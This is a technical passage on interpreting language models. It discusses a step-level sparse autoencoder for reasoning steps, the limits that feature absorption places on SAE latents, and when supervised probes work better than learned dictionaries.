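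*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole written step at once. The encoder is a small language model that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and summarises them in one vector. A further layer with an L1 penalty makes this vector sparse. A second language model must then reproduce the current step's text from the sparse vector and the earlier text. Because this decoder already receives the earlier steps, the sparse vector only needs to hold what the current step adds.

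On grade-school mathematics problems, a small network predicted whether a step was correct with 79–81% accuracy from the step-level sparse vector and 74% from an ordinary SAE's latents combined over the whole step. Always guessing the more common answer would have been 70% accurate. On harder problems, the ordinary SAE's latents gave slightly higher accuracy, at 87% compared with 83–86%. The step-level vector was far better for predicting a step's length, with an error of about 2 tokens instead of 26.

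These tests did not measure absorption, and there is no good reason to assume the method reduces it. Its L1 penalty favors merging nested features, as L1 penalties usually do, so a latent for "adds two prices" could absorb "performs an addition". Tightening the penalty also made the latents harder to describe. On the grade-school problems, the F1 score of automatically extracted descriptions fell from 79% at the loosest of three settings to 53% at the tightest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to several concepts sharing one latent.

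The method's latents describe a written step as the encoder represents it, so they would not show that a model had worked out "Texas" internally before writing "Austin". An inactive latent is also weaker evidence that the reasoning doesn't use a value than it would be in an ordinary SAE. If a step reuses a number from the previous step, the sparse vector need not store that number, even though the reasoning depends on it.

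### When the variable has a name

If the analyst can name the variable in advance, supervised methods are usually a better choice than any of these dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised baselines. Similarly, distributed alignment search, a supervised method, performed best on the causal-variable benchmark. A probe for "Texas" has no sparsity penalty that favors not activating on Dallas. If it misses Dallas anyway, the analyst can add examples or try another layer, whereas fixing an absorbed latent requires retraining the dictionary.

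A probe can also help an analyst choose among several dictionaries for the same layer. The analyst can check which one has a "Texas" latent that activates on most of the Texan cities the probe detects. For a named variable, this check is more informative than an absorption score averaged over 26 letters.

None of this helps when the variable is unknown, because a probe can find only what its labels describe. A model may use a variable that nobody would think to label. For example, an analyst studying addition might train a probe for "carry the 1" and never learn that the model also represents particular pairs of final digits, as Ameisen and colleagues found. Researchers train dictionaries mainly to discover such variables, but absorption is also hardest to detect for these variables. An analyst who does not know that a variable exists cannot measure how often its latent fails to activate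 when the variable is present.
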